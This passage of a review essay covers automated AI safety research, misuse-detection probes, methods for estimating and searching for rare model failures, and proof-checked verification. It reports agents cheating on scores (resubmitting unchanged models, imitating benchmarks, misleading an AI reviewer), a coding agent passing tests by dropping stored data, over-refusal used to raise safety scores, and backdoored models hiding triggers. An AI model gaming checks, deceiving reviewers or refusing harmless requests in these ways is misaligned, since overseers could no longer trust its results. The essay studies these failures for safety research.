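The agents' methods lowered this rating for almost every failure and conversation length, but not always by much. The best method against deception closed 82% of the gap on its benchmarks. In three-turn audits, the method selected for testing lowered the deception rating from 7.5 to about 5.7, a little over a quarter of the way to the safest rating. A method from the middle of the leaderboard did just as well. Against prompt injection, the selected method lowered the rating from 8.7 to 2.1, and a method from the middle of the leaderboard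 reached 2.5. Higher benchmark scores may have stopped leading to better audit ratings, or models this small may not be able to behave much better. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures, too few to tell which explanation is right.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers, with 2.5 years of experience on average, to propose methods for the same benchmarks. The researchers could spend up to eight hours on each proposal and produced 30, covering seven of the ten failures. For all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human proposal, after an average of 6.4 hours of search. An agent cost about 4 dollars an hour in model use, and a researcher cost 150.

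Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a direct comparison. The human researchers never saw a result, so they couldn't adjust anything that didn't work. For three of the seven failures, no human proposal both passed the capability check and scored above zero, which is unsurprising for first drafts. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. For deception, the best human and AI methods shared the core idea of training the model towards its own honest answers so that pressure no longer changes what it says. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the value of many quick trials than for the quality of the agents' ideas.

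Chen and colleagues found that starting from a human proposal didn't help the agents. The 30 runs that began with one reached similar scores to the 30 that didn't. Wen and colleagues found that assigned directions do help, but their directions were vague, whereas the human proposals were complete methods. When Chen and colleagues gave each of five agents a different human proposal, the search was more varied at first, but the extra variety was gone after about 20 methods.

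### Larger models and side effects

Fixing one failure can make another worse, so Chen and colleagues also ran searches that scored ten safety problems together, using Petri audits. Twelve agents worked for a week on a model with 32 billion parameters, and another twelve on one with 72 billion. The average harm rating fell from 6.2 to 4.9 on the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 on the larger one, and the winning methods made none of the ten problems significantly worse.

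The easiest way to raise the score was to make the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones. Chen and colleagues had foreseen this and rejected any method that made the model refuse harmless requests measurably more often. On the smaller model, 69 of the 73 rejected methods failed this check. One of them had the highest safety score of any method, 48, while the best permitted method scored 22. The check worked because over-refusal is common and easy to measure, but a rare side effect would probably have gone unnoticed.

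In the trial closest to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve a slightly stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could change only the training data. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples and brought the model's combined audit score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

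That is impressive for so little data. However, the reported audits are the same ones the search used to choose its winner, and they cover only ten failures. Anthropic's full training has to deal with everything else as well, and this comparison doesn't measure whether it also makes some rare failure rarer.

After the runs, an AI monitor read the records of all 1,601 methods, and Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed cheating in 39 of them (2.4%). In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by luck. In ten it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve its plan; some cases involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. The 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues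 note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

On Anthropic's blog, the study is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title omits "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which fits the evidence better. Some failures have no benchmark, so the agents have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues explain that these failures may be new or too minor in weaker models to have justified a benchmark, even though they could be dangerous in stronger ones. They suggest training a model to predict the next generation's failures from those of earlier generations, and developing better ways to estimate rare risks.

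They also expect slower progress on failures that appear only when an agent works for days. The agents could try so many ideas because each took about half an hour to train. If each idea took two days to test, five agents working in parallel would need two months to test 150.

### A search for misuse detectors

Google DeepMind used automated search to improve a safeguard that detects when users ask a model for help with cyberattacks. The safeguard, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026), uses probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity as it processes a request and take very little compute to run. The researchers used AlphaEvolve to design the probe. In AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the highest-scoring versions. It tried about 2,500 designs.

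The search minimised a weighted error rate combining missed attacks and false alarms. False alarms on ordinary requests counted most because nearly all real requests are harmless. For its main results, the paper weights one percentage point of these false alarms as heavily as ten points of missed attacks.

AlphaEvolve closed about half the gap between the starting design and the best performance that Kramár and colleagues thought a probe could achieve. Its final design did about as well as their own best design. The score didn't include jailbreaks, which make up the last two rows of the table.

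| Type of error | Starting design | AlphaEvolve's final design |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short requests | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 87.9% | 4.8% |
| Missed attacks spread over a conversation | 35.9% | 32.1% |
| Missed attacks using published jailbreaks | 2.4% | 11.3% |
| Missed attacks disguised as stories by an AI | 43.4% | 27.6% |

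The final design catches most of the attacks in very long prompts, which the starting design nearly always missed. It also does better against attacks disguised as stories, but it misses almost five times as many published jailbreaks as the starting design. Each column describes one trained probe at one alarm threshold, so chance or the choice of threshold may explain part of the difference. Still, the search lowered the overall error rate while one kind of failure that its score didn't measure became more common and another became less common.

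Noise and loopholes were problems here too. Kramár and colleagues think a large early improvement came partly from lucky random seeds, and the gains on new data were smaller than the search's scores suggested. They also used AlphaEvolve to write jailbreaks for testing the probes. In early runs, it sometimes wrote prompts so long that they crashed the servers, because the scoring program counted a missing response as a success. They recommend starting with a short search, tracking measures that the search isn't optimising, and fixing the scoring before a longer run. Their wider findings about probes helped Google deploy them in Gemini.

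### How agents do at capability research

A clear score doesn't guarantee success in capability research either. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) answers its title question with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". It describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether a model can invent a training technique as good as one that people have recently published and the model has never seen. The human technique lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempts by recent leading models achieved only 15% of the human technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing.

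This result looks much worse than the 0.97 in weak-to-strong supervision, but the human baselines were different. Epoch AI compared the agents with a finished, published technique, while Wen and colleagues compared theirs with two people who had spent a week tuning older methods.

Many research questions have no score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, one question to each agent. Both questions bear on safety. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting distribution shift in models that work with tables of data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented computing power to write a paper, which one of the original paper's authors then reviewed.

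The agents handled nearly all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines. But human reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the original authors', and then dropped them after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. Their own AI reviewer had rejected every draft and named many of the flaws the human reviewers found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments, and both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

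One of their mistakes is directly relevant to rare failures. The agent working on tables tried six signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no useful internal signal exists. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". A safety researcher would make the same mistake by trying six possible triggers, seeing no misbehaviour, and declaring the model free of triggers.

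Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. They may have behaved better than Wen and colleagues' agents because they had no numerical score to raise, but two papers are too few to tell.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the questions, which may have made them harsher. However, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and nearly all the same problems appeared. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about AI improving itself, and say they recruited collaborators who don't all share it.

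Kapoor and Narayanan expect quick progress where success is easy to verify, but they point out that the slowest part of research limits the pace of the whole. If agents did 80% of safety research a hundred times faster and the other 20% took as long as before, the work would still take about 21% of the original time, so it would be less than five times as fast.

### Rare failures remain untested

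The failures that Chen and colleagues' agents worked on were common from the start, so benchmarks of about 200 items could show a substantial improvement. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 uses would have an 18% chance of appearing at all in 200 tests.

The audits go further, because the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour. In the searches on larger models, each candidate went through 548 conversations. If none of them shows a particular failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.5% on its rate in such audits. The rate in ordinary use may be much lower, but the study doesn't measure how the two rates are related. An auditor also has no particular reason to try the specific trigger that a failure might depend on.

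It is therefore unknown whether the winning methods make rare failures more common, less common or neither. A method that makes a model more honest in many ordinary situations may well make it more honest in unusual ones too, and the gains on held-out benchmarks and in audits are some evidence for this. The searches on a single benchmark and the Gemini probe's weakness against published jailbreaks are reasons to doubt it.

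Researchers could test directly whether models with better benchmark scores are also less likely to respond to a planted trigger. They could plant one in a small model, as in the sleeper-agent experiments, and ask agents to fix an ordinary failure such as sycophancy without telling them about the trigger. Because the researchers already know the trigger, they could quickly try it on all 150 or so of the resulting models. However, a planted trigger may differ from anything that ordinary training produces.

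## Can rare failures be estimated or found without waiting for them?

A tester who sees no failures learns little about how often a very rare failure happens, but a language model provides more information than a count of failures. It writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it calculates a probability for every possible next one. A tester who can read those probabilities can work out how likely the model was to write a particular harmful answer, even one it would give only once in a million attempts. Several estimation methods use this kind of information. A tester can also try to make the model fail instead of measuring how often it does.

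### Sampling from a more dangerous model

Importance sampling, an old statistical technique, estimates the rate of a rare failure by studying an altered version of the model that fails more often. The tester draws $k$ answers $x_1, \dots, x_k$ from the altered version and calculates

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $p(x_i)$ and $q(x_i)$ are the probabilities with which the original and the altered model write the answer $x_i$, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. An answer that the altered model writes a thousand times too often therefore counts for only a thousandth as much.

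Suppose a model has only two harmful answers to a question. It writes answer A with probability 0.00008 and answer B with probability 0.00002, so it fails on average once in 10,000 attempts. An altered version writes each with probability 0.1. The tester samples 500 answers from the altered version and weights each harmful one by its original probability divided by its altered probability. The tester can expect about 50 copies of A, each with a weight of 0.00008/0.1 = 0.0008, and about 50 copies of B, each with a weight of 0.0002. These weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the true failure rate. The typical error of this estimate is about 11%. The tester would need around 860,000 answers from the original model to get the same accuracy.

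The method is unreliable when the altered version produces some failure much less often than the original does. Suppose the original writes A with probability 0.00002 and B with probability 0.00008, while the altered version writes A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.000001. B will be missing from the 500 answers in about 1,999 of every 2,000 tests, and the estimate will then be about 0.00002, five times too low. In the remaining test, B appears and its weight of 80 raises the estimate to about 0.16, 1,600 times too high. The average over many tests is still correct, but a tester who runs only one will probably see no sign of B.

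So the altered version has to fail often and in the same ways as the original. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built one by steering the model's internal activity. They averaged this activity over safe examples and over unsafe ones, then added a multiple of the difference while the model wrote. They tried different settings, such as how strongly to steer and when to hand over to the original model, to find those that gave the most stable estimates.

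Angell and colleagues also showed why one answer per question is a poor test. They put 313 harmful queries to five models without a jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the queries. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each query, 74.0% of the queries received at least one harmful answer, compared with 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. With few samples, Llama answered fewer queries harmfully than Qwen, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples per query. An automated researcher that compared the two models on a few answers per query would pick the one that is worse against a persistent user.

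An AI judge decided which answers were harmful, and with so many samples, even rare errors by the judge can inflate the result. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of queries would appear to produce a harmful answer at least once, even for a perfectly safe model. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of queries for another model, Olmo-3-7B. False alarms therefore can't explain most of the result for Llama, unless Llama's harmless answers are much harder to judge.

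Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to match the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. They could check the match only for failures common enough to appear in the ordinary samples.

Small changes in wording had large effects on the estimated risk. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each query 25 times without trying to make it more effective as an attack. For one query, which asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully was about five in a trillion. For the riskiest rewrite, which used the word "belittle", the estimate was 1.5 in 1,000. The second figure is easy to check by sampling, but the first is far too small. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore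 a poor guide to what users will experience.

To use this method, a tester needs the model's weights, a judge of harm, a list of queries and some examples of unsafe behaviour. The examples are hard to get if nobody has yet seen the failure. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, avoid needing them by training a copy of the model to fail more often while keeping it close to the original. Their method does require a score that rises smoothly as the copy gets closer to failing. They tested it on more than 300 artificial events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For the simplest kind of event, the appearance of a given token, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling at probabilities below one in ten million, even when training is included.

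The models in that experiment were small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters, and the method is harder to apply to longer outputs. The weight of an answer is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens, so small differences compound. If the copy is 1% more likely than the original to choose each token of a 1,000-token answer, it is about 21,000 times as likely to write the whole answer, and an agent that works for hours writes far more than 1,000 tokens.

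### Estimating without an example

Importance sampling gives a useful estimate only if the altered model fails during the test. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for methods that don't need an observed failure. They defined a problem called low-probability estimation, which others had studied for image recognition. The tester has a model and an exact description of how its inputs arise, and has to estimate how often the output has a property that is too rare to measure by counting. In their version, the model always gives the same output for the same input, so all the randomness comes from the inputs.

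Wu and Hilton used very small language models with one, two or four layers. The inputs were random strings in eight styles, such as hexadecimal digits or fragments of Python code, and the rare event was the model predicting one particular token next. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each style to learn the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then allowed each method about 65,000 runs.

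Some of the methods used forms of importance sampling to search for inputs likely to trigger the event. The others, called activation extrapolation, don't need to find such an input. The best of these splits the model's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts and assumes that they vary independently. The tester can then combine the first part from any input with the second part from any other, which turns 65,000 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of artificial states that would produce the target token.

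Importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still thought activation extrapolation worth pursuing, because it is sometimes easy to estimate an output's probability even when searching for an input that produces it is hopeless. For example, a cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but anyone can estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random. The backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues described also have triggers that no efficient search can find.

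Wu and Hilton suggest a way to use such estimates on a model that behaves well only when its inputs appear to come from training. The tester would choose a distribution so broad that it gives at least a tiny probability to every input the model might receive in use, and then estimate the chance of a catastrophic action. This would require a definition of catastrophe so strict that no model would take such an action by accident, and an estimator that can distinguish an extremely small probability from zero.

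Current estimators are far from able to do this. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same small models. For the rarest events, methods that search for inputs that trigger the event often found none and estimated its probability as zero. Activation extrapolation avoided these zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu's own method moves step by step through the model's possible internal states towards those that produce the target token. It was less biased, but its errors varied more from one token to another. Which method did best depended on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it.

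Parulekar and Liu's method can also reach internal states that no real text would produce. Even the true probabilities were uncertain at the low end, because an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs. They describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not a safety certificate, and leave realistic prompts and long outputs to future work.

It may sometimes be possible to estimate rare failures without sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculates a network's average output from its weights. According to Parulekar and Liu, this approach can outperform sampling even for rare events, but the results so far cover only networks with random weights and simple, exactly specified inputs. For a trained model, the calculation would also have to account for learned structure.

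### Dividing a rare event into stages

A rare event is easier to measure if it happens in stages that are each fairly common. If an event $F$ can occur only after $F_1$, then $F_2$, and so on up to $F_m = F$, its probability is

$$P(F) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F_m \mid F_{m-1}).$$

A tester can estimate the probability of a rare failure by dividing the path to it into stages that are each more likely. The tester samples until some cases reach the first stage, starts new samples from those cases, and repeats this for each later stage. If there are five stages, and the chance of reaching each one from the one before is one in ten, the probability of failure is one in 100,000. According to *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), estimating this probability to within about 10% takes around 10 million ordinary samples, but only about 100,000 with this method, using 20,000 per stage.

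The stages are hard to define. An engineer can say how close a bridge came to its breaking point, but it is less clear what it means for a chatbot to have come close to a jailbreak. Wang and colleagues record a safety classifier's internal activity on examples that people or a judge have labelled harmful or harmless. They then score a new response by how far towards the harmful end the classifier's activity on it lies. Increasingly high scores serve as the stages.

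On attacks that an AI model had written, Wang and colleagues' estimates differed from directly measured rates by 2.6% on average, although the measured rates were uncertain by about 28%. The test was also easier than it sounds, because the attacks succeeded between 5% and 25% of the time. The overall failure rate was low only because the researchers multiplied these success rates by an assumed share of attackers among users, such as one in 1,000, and assumed that harmless requests added almost nothing to the failure rate. On a different style of attack, the error rose to about 42%, and it fell to 2.9% only after they recalibrated the method on labelled examples of that style.

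Under its assumptions, the method mathematically guarantees at most a 5% chance that an estimate is more than 20 times too high. It gives no similar limit on how far an estimate can be too low, which is the more dangerous error.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea while the model is writing. At intervals, the method shifts the sampling budget towards the partial answers that look most likely to end in the failure. It needs no second model, but it does need some way to tell which partial answers those are.

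Some tasks have natural stages. To test whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, evaluators can start it at the beginning of each milestone and see whether it gets to the next one. In a published example from 2024, two older Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculated what a record like this implies about an agent that keeps trying. If each attempt passes a milestone with a small probability $p$, the chance of completing $k$ milestones within $B$ attempts is roughly

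$$Bp^k \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{(Bp)^k}{k!}.$$

The first expression applies if every failure sends the agent back to the start, and the second applies if the agent keeps the milestones it has already passed.

Suppose the evaluators want 97.5% confidence that the agent's chance of completing the task is at most 1%. If a failure erases all progress, the forty failed tests support this claim for up to 169 attempts by a simple formula, or 185 by a more exact computer calculation. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they support it for only 10. An agent that can save its files may be closer to the second case.

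These figures assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than in the tests, whatever happened earlier. The tests can't show this. Suppose an agent finds a useful tool in one campaign out of ten, and always passes two milestones with the tool but never passes either without it. It passes each milestone 10% of the time, and its chance of passing both in two attempts is also 10%, but multiplying the two rates would give 1%. The calculation also assumes that the evaluators have listed every milestone and that there is no other route to the goal.

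### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

The probability that a particular query produces a given harmful behaviour, which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call its elicitation probability, varies greatly between queries. Most of the danger often comes from a few of the riskiest. Jones and colleagues measured these probabilities for a few hundred queries and used the ten highest to forecast the highest among tens of thousands. They relied on a regularity predicted by extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$

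$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-c},$$

where $C$ and $c$ are constants that the tester fits to the data.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, it will be about 2.7 for one query in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The riskiest query among 100,000 would then produce the harmful behaviour about once in 60 attempts, even though sampling one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would very probably find nothing.

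In tests on older Claude models, Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts must have been off by much more than a factor of ten. To limit computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence instead of any harmful answer. Angell and colleagues propose importance sampling as a better way to estimate the probabilities that such forecasts require.

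This method requires that test queries come from the same distribution as real queries, and that risk rises smoothly towards the extremes. A secret password breaks the second condition. A query that contains the password always produces the failure, but queries without it may all have a negligible elicitation probability, which gives no indication that the failure exists.

### Using an estimate as a safety score

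An automated researcher could use these methods to make progress where simply counting failures is useless, because an estimate can distinguish between models that have all passed the same tests. Telling a failure rate of one in a million from one in two million takes about 47 million ordinary tests per model. A 10- to 20-fold reduction would bring this down to a few million, and the 800-fold reduction that Yang and colleagues measured would bring it down to about 59,000 if it carried over.

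Selecting models by score causes the same problem as before, on a larger scale. With 128 samples per estimate, Yang and colleagues' method had a 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16, for the rarest events on their smaller model. Suppose an agent uses a similar estimator to compare 150 equally safe models, and its errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The lowest estimate will typically be about 40 times too low. Because this error is due to chance, testing the selected model again with new samples would reveal most of it.

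New samples won't help if the search has exploited the estimator. With importance sampling, a training method could get a low failure estimate by changing how the model represents refusal, so that the old way of steering no longer produces a harmful altered version. That version would seldom fail, and the estimate would fall even if the unaltered model was as dangerous as before. The developer could build a new altered version for every candidate, or check the selected candidate with one built in a different way. Wang and colleagues' method has a similar weakness, because its calibration may be wrong for a newly trained model. An agent could also lower a forecast like Jones and colleagues' by training the model to refuse the riskiest test queries, so each candidate would need new queries.

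Testing by milestones gives an agent less feedback, because once a model has failed every attempt at every milestone, its safety score is perfect and can't rise even if the model becomes safer.

Wu and Hilton also propose training a model directly to lower its estimated failure probability. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding inputs that cause failures and training on them. With activation extrapolation, it could, in principle, reduce failures that no search has found. But activation extrapolation assumes that two parts of the model's internal state vary independently, and training the model to lower the estimate could make that assumption false. Nobody has yet shown that such training makes a large model safer.

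### Searching for failures

One reproducible example is enough to prove that a failure exists. Anyone with access to the model can check it by running the same input, several times if the model fails only occasionally, without having to trust whoever found it. This makes the search for failures one of the easier parts of safety research to automate. An agent can easily try many attacks, its score rises when an attack works better, and a success is direct evidence, as in capability research. By March 2026, AI agents were devising stronger attacks than the ones people had published.

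The search still needs a reliable scorer. Without one, an agent can score points for false successes like AlphaEvolve's server-crashing prompts. But these mistakes are easy to correct, because a person has to check only the few attacks the agent reports, not the millions of tests that found nothing.

Finding an input that causes a failure doesn't show how often the failure occurs. Yang and colleagues note that a jailbreak may produce harm every time it is used, yet ordinary users may never type it. A search for failures can still help estimate their frequency. Wu and Hilton show that any method of finding failures can be used for importance sampling, provided that the tester can calculate each input's probability under both the original distribution and the search. Estimates can also guide the search, as when Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to divide computing power among several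 attacking models.

### When a failed search is strong evidence

A search that finds nothing may mean that the model is safe or that the search was poor. Kaur, whose theorems show how little a clean benchmark can establish about very rare harms, extends the same reasoning to any kind of search. Let $q_1$ be the probability that a search finds a failure in an unsafe model, and $q_0$ the probability that it finds one in a model whose risk is acceptable. The second number needn't be zero, since an acceptable model may still fail occasionally. Each failed search then provides

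$$\kappa = \left|\log_2\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right|$$

bits of evidence that the model is acceptable, where one bit halves the odds that it is unsafe. Kaur calls $\kappa$ the discrimination of the search.

The table shows how a tester who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is unsafe should revise that estimate when the searches find nothing. It uses Kaur's illustrative values, which aren't measurements of any real method, and adds two rows for comparison.

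| Chance of finding a failure in an unsafe model | Chance in an acceptable model | Failed searches | Belief that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 90% | 10% | 5 | 0.002% |
| 90% | 85% | 1 | 40% |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 12% |
| 90% | 90% | any number | 50% |

If a harm occurs once in 1,000 uses, about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts provide as much evidence of safety as one failed search of the kind in the first row. The attack in the last row breaks safe and unsafe models equally often, so its failure provides no evidence about whether a model is safe, even though its success rate is high. Published attack success rates usually correspond to $q_1$ alone, so a reader can't tell from them how much evidence a failed attack provides.

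To measure $q_1$, testers need a positive control, meaning a model they know to be unsafe. They can plant a failure in a model, give it to a search team that doesn't know what the failure is, and count how often the team finds it. The Microsoft scanner, for example, detected 36 of 41 poisoned models, missing about one in eight. If it never raised false alarms, a clean scan would be about one eighth as likely for a poisoned model as for a sound one, which would lower a 50% suspicion that a model is poisoned to about 11%. This calculation is valid only if a real hidden failure is as easy to detect as the planted ones. If no efficient search can find a backdoor, $q_1$ is practically zero, and a failed search provides almost no evidence that the backdoor is absent.

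Researchers can also easily count one search as many. If an expert tries a hundred prompts and bases each one on the model's previous replies, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared information. This is a problem for automated search because a thousand failed campaigns by copies of one AI attacker may provide little more evidence than one, since the copies may all overlook the same kind of failure.

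The model under test may also recognise tests and hide its failure, while the control readily reveals its planted one. The value of $q_1$ for the control would then be too high, and Kaur's formula would overstate how reassuring a search that finds nothing is. Still, developers often have suitable control models already and could easily report how many planted failures their search teams found.

### Training on the failures that a search finds

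In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model fail and then train the model on them. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, used it to try to make a particular failure extremely rare. One language model proposed continuations of a text, and a second, the classifier, had to block every continuation in which someone was injured. Contractors looked for injuries that the classifier missed, partly with a tool that helped them find and adjust promising examples, and Ziegler and colleagues trained the classifier on the results.

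After this training, contractors needed 26 minutes to find a failure with the tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. The classifier did as well as before on ordinary text. This was real progress on a deliberately simple task, but a person with the tool could still find about two failures an hour. The gain was much too small for a system where one failure is a catastrophe. Ziegler and colleagues called for stronger search tools and better ways to measure high reliability. Wu and Hilton later took up the measurement problem.

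Search time is also an ambiguous measure of safety. It doubles if half of the failures disappear, but it also rises if only the easily found ones disappear. Wu and Hilton note that protection against one search method generally transfers poorly to others. In their 2024 sleeper-agent experiments, Hubinger and colleagues found that adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour instead of removing it.

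One response was latent adversarial training, in which developers disturb a model's internal activity until the model misbehaves, then train it to behave well despite the disturbance. They don't have to find an input that would cause the same activity, so according to Wu and Hilton the method can work even when searching over inputs is very hard. But it can't cover every possible disturbance, and developers must still be able to recognise the behaviour they want to remove.

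### The failure has to have a definition

Every method here needs a definition of failure. Yang and colleagues use a rule that labels each output as a failure or not, Wang and colleagues need labelled examples, and Jones and colleagues look for a specific sentence or keyword. Kaur points out that the definition also affects the harm rate, since a stricter judge that flags borderline responses produces a higher rate for the same model, sometimes high enough for an ordinary benchmark to measure.

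An automated search for failures normally keeps only what its score rewards. This is a minor obstacle for failures that a program can detect, such as deleting a database, but a serious one for deception, or for research advice that is wrong in ways no reviewer notices. A search might come across an example that people would recognise as a new kind of failure, but it would normally discard that example if the score didn't reward it.

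Wu and Hilton suggest using another model to define a vague failure precisely. To study how often a model writes faulty code, for instance, one could ask GPT-4 whether each program contains a bug and count "yes" as a failure. The estimate would then be the probability that GPT-4 reports a bug. If an agent planted a flaw that GPT-4 couldn't recognise, even a perfect estimator would not count it, and an automated search would discard the flawed program as an unsuccessful attack.

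## Can mathematical guarantees replace testing?

A proof can cover every possible input, including those nobody has tested. For example, $n(n+1)$ is even for every whole number $n$. Testing cannot prove this, because there are infinitely many numbers to try, but a short argument can. One of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, and an even number times any whole number is even.

Proofs matter for automated research because a computer can check them. In Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker, a small program confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Finding a proof may take an enormous search, but checking it is mechanical. A computer can therefore score an agent on whether it has proved a claim about every input. If the claim is false for even one input in a trillion, it has no valid proof, so the agent can't pass by handling only the common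 cases.

### Searching with a proof as the gate

*FizzBuzz at the Frontier* (Gopinathan, 2026) describes a small example in which AI agents wrote 1,053 lines of low-level code to play FizzBuzz and kept tuning it for speed. FizzBuzz is a counting game in which "Fizz" replaces multiples of 3 and "Buzz" replaces multiples of 5, and programmers compete to print the sequence as fast as possible. One Lean theorem certifies every byte that the agents' program prints, on up to 64 parallel threads. The program's slowest run produced 334 gigabytes a second, more than the fastest human-written program on the same machine. The agents optimized for speed, an average-case measure, while the theorem ruled out any change that would have made the output wrong.

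Tests are a weaker check than proofs. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, recalls a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, a change that passed every test. Requiring a proof that stored data can always be recovered would have blocked the change, but only if someone had thought to require it.

Researchers can avoid writing such a demand from scratch by using an existing program as the standard. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents look for a faster version of a program and have to prove that it behaves exactly like the original. They found verified improvements, but the gains were smaller for whole applications than for single functions, and in four scenarios the application got no faster. Safety researchers usually lack a trusted original, such as a model that never deceives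 anyone, and they would have less need for a method of making such a model if they already had one.

### Very large proofs

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude.

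People didn't have to read the whole proof to know that it was right. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds. Mathlib, a shared library of checked mathematics, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof, and two of them have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) recorded that all 175,187 modules compiled, that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that one independent checker checked the whole proof in under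 28 minutes.

Such precautions are necessary when an AI writes the proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, says that Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that can let a false proof through. It advises readers to run some tests before they trust AI-generated Lean code. OpenAI released 722 papers in October 2026, around 45% of them with such code, and for many of the papers nobody had yet run such tests systematically. An agent that earns its score from a proof checker has the same incentive to cheat as the agents that extracted answers from Wen and colleagues' scoring program. It could prove a subtly different statement, add a convenient axiom or exploit a bug in the checker. The checks on the Riemann proof would catch all of these unless a bug affected every checker at once, and they take very little work compared with finding the proof.

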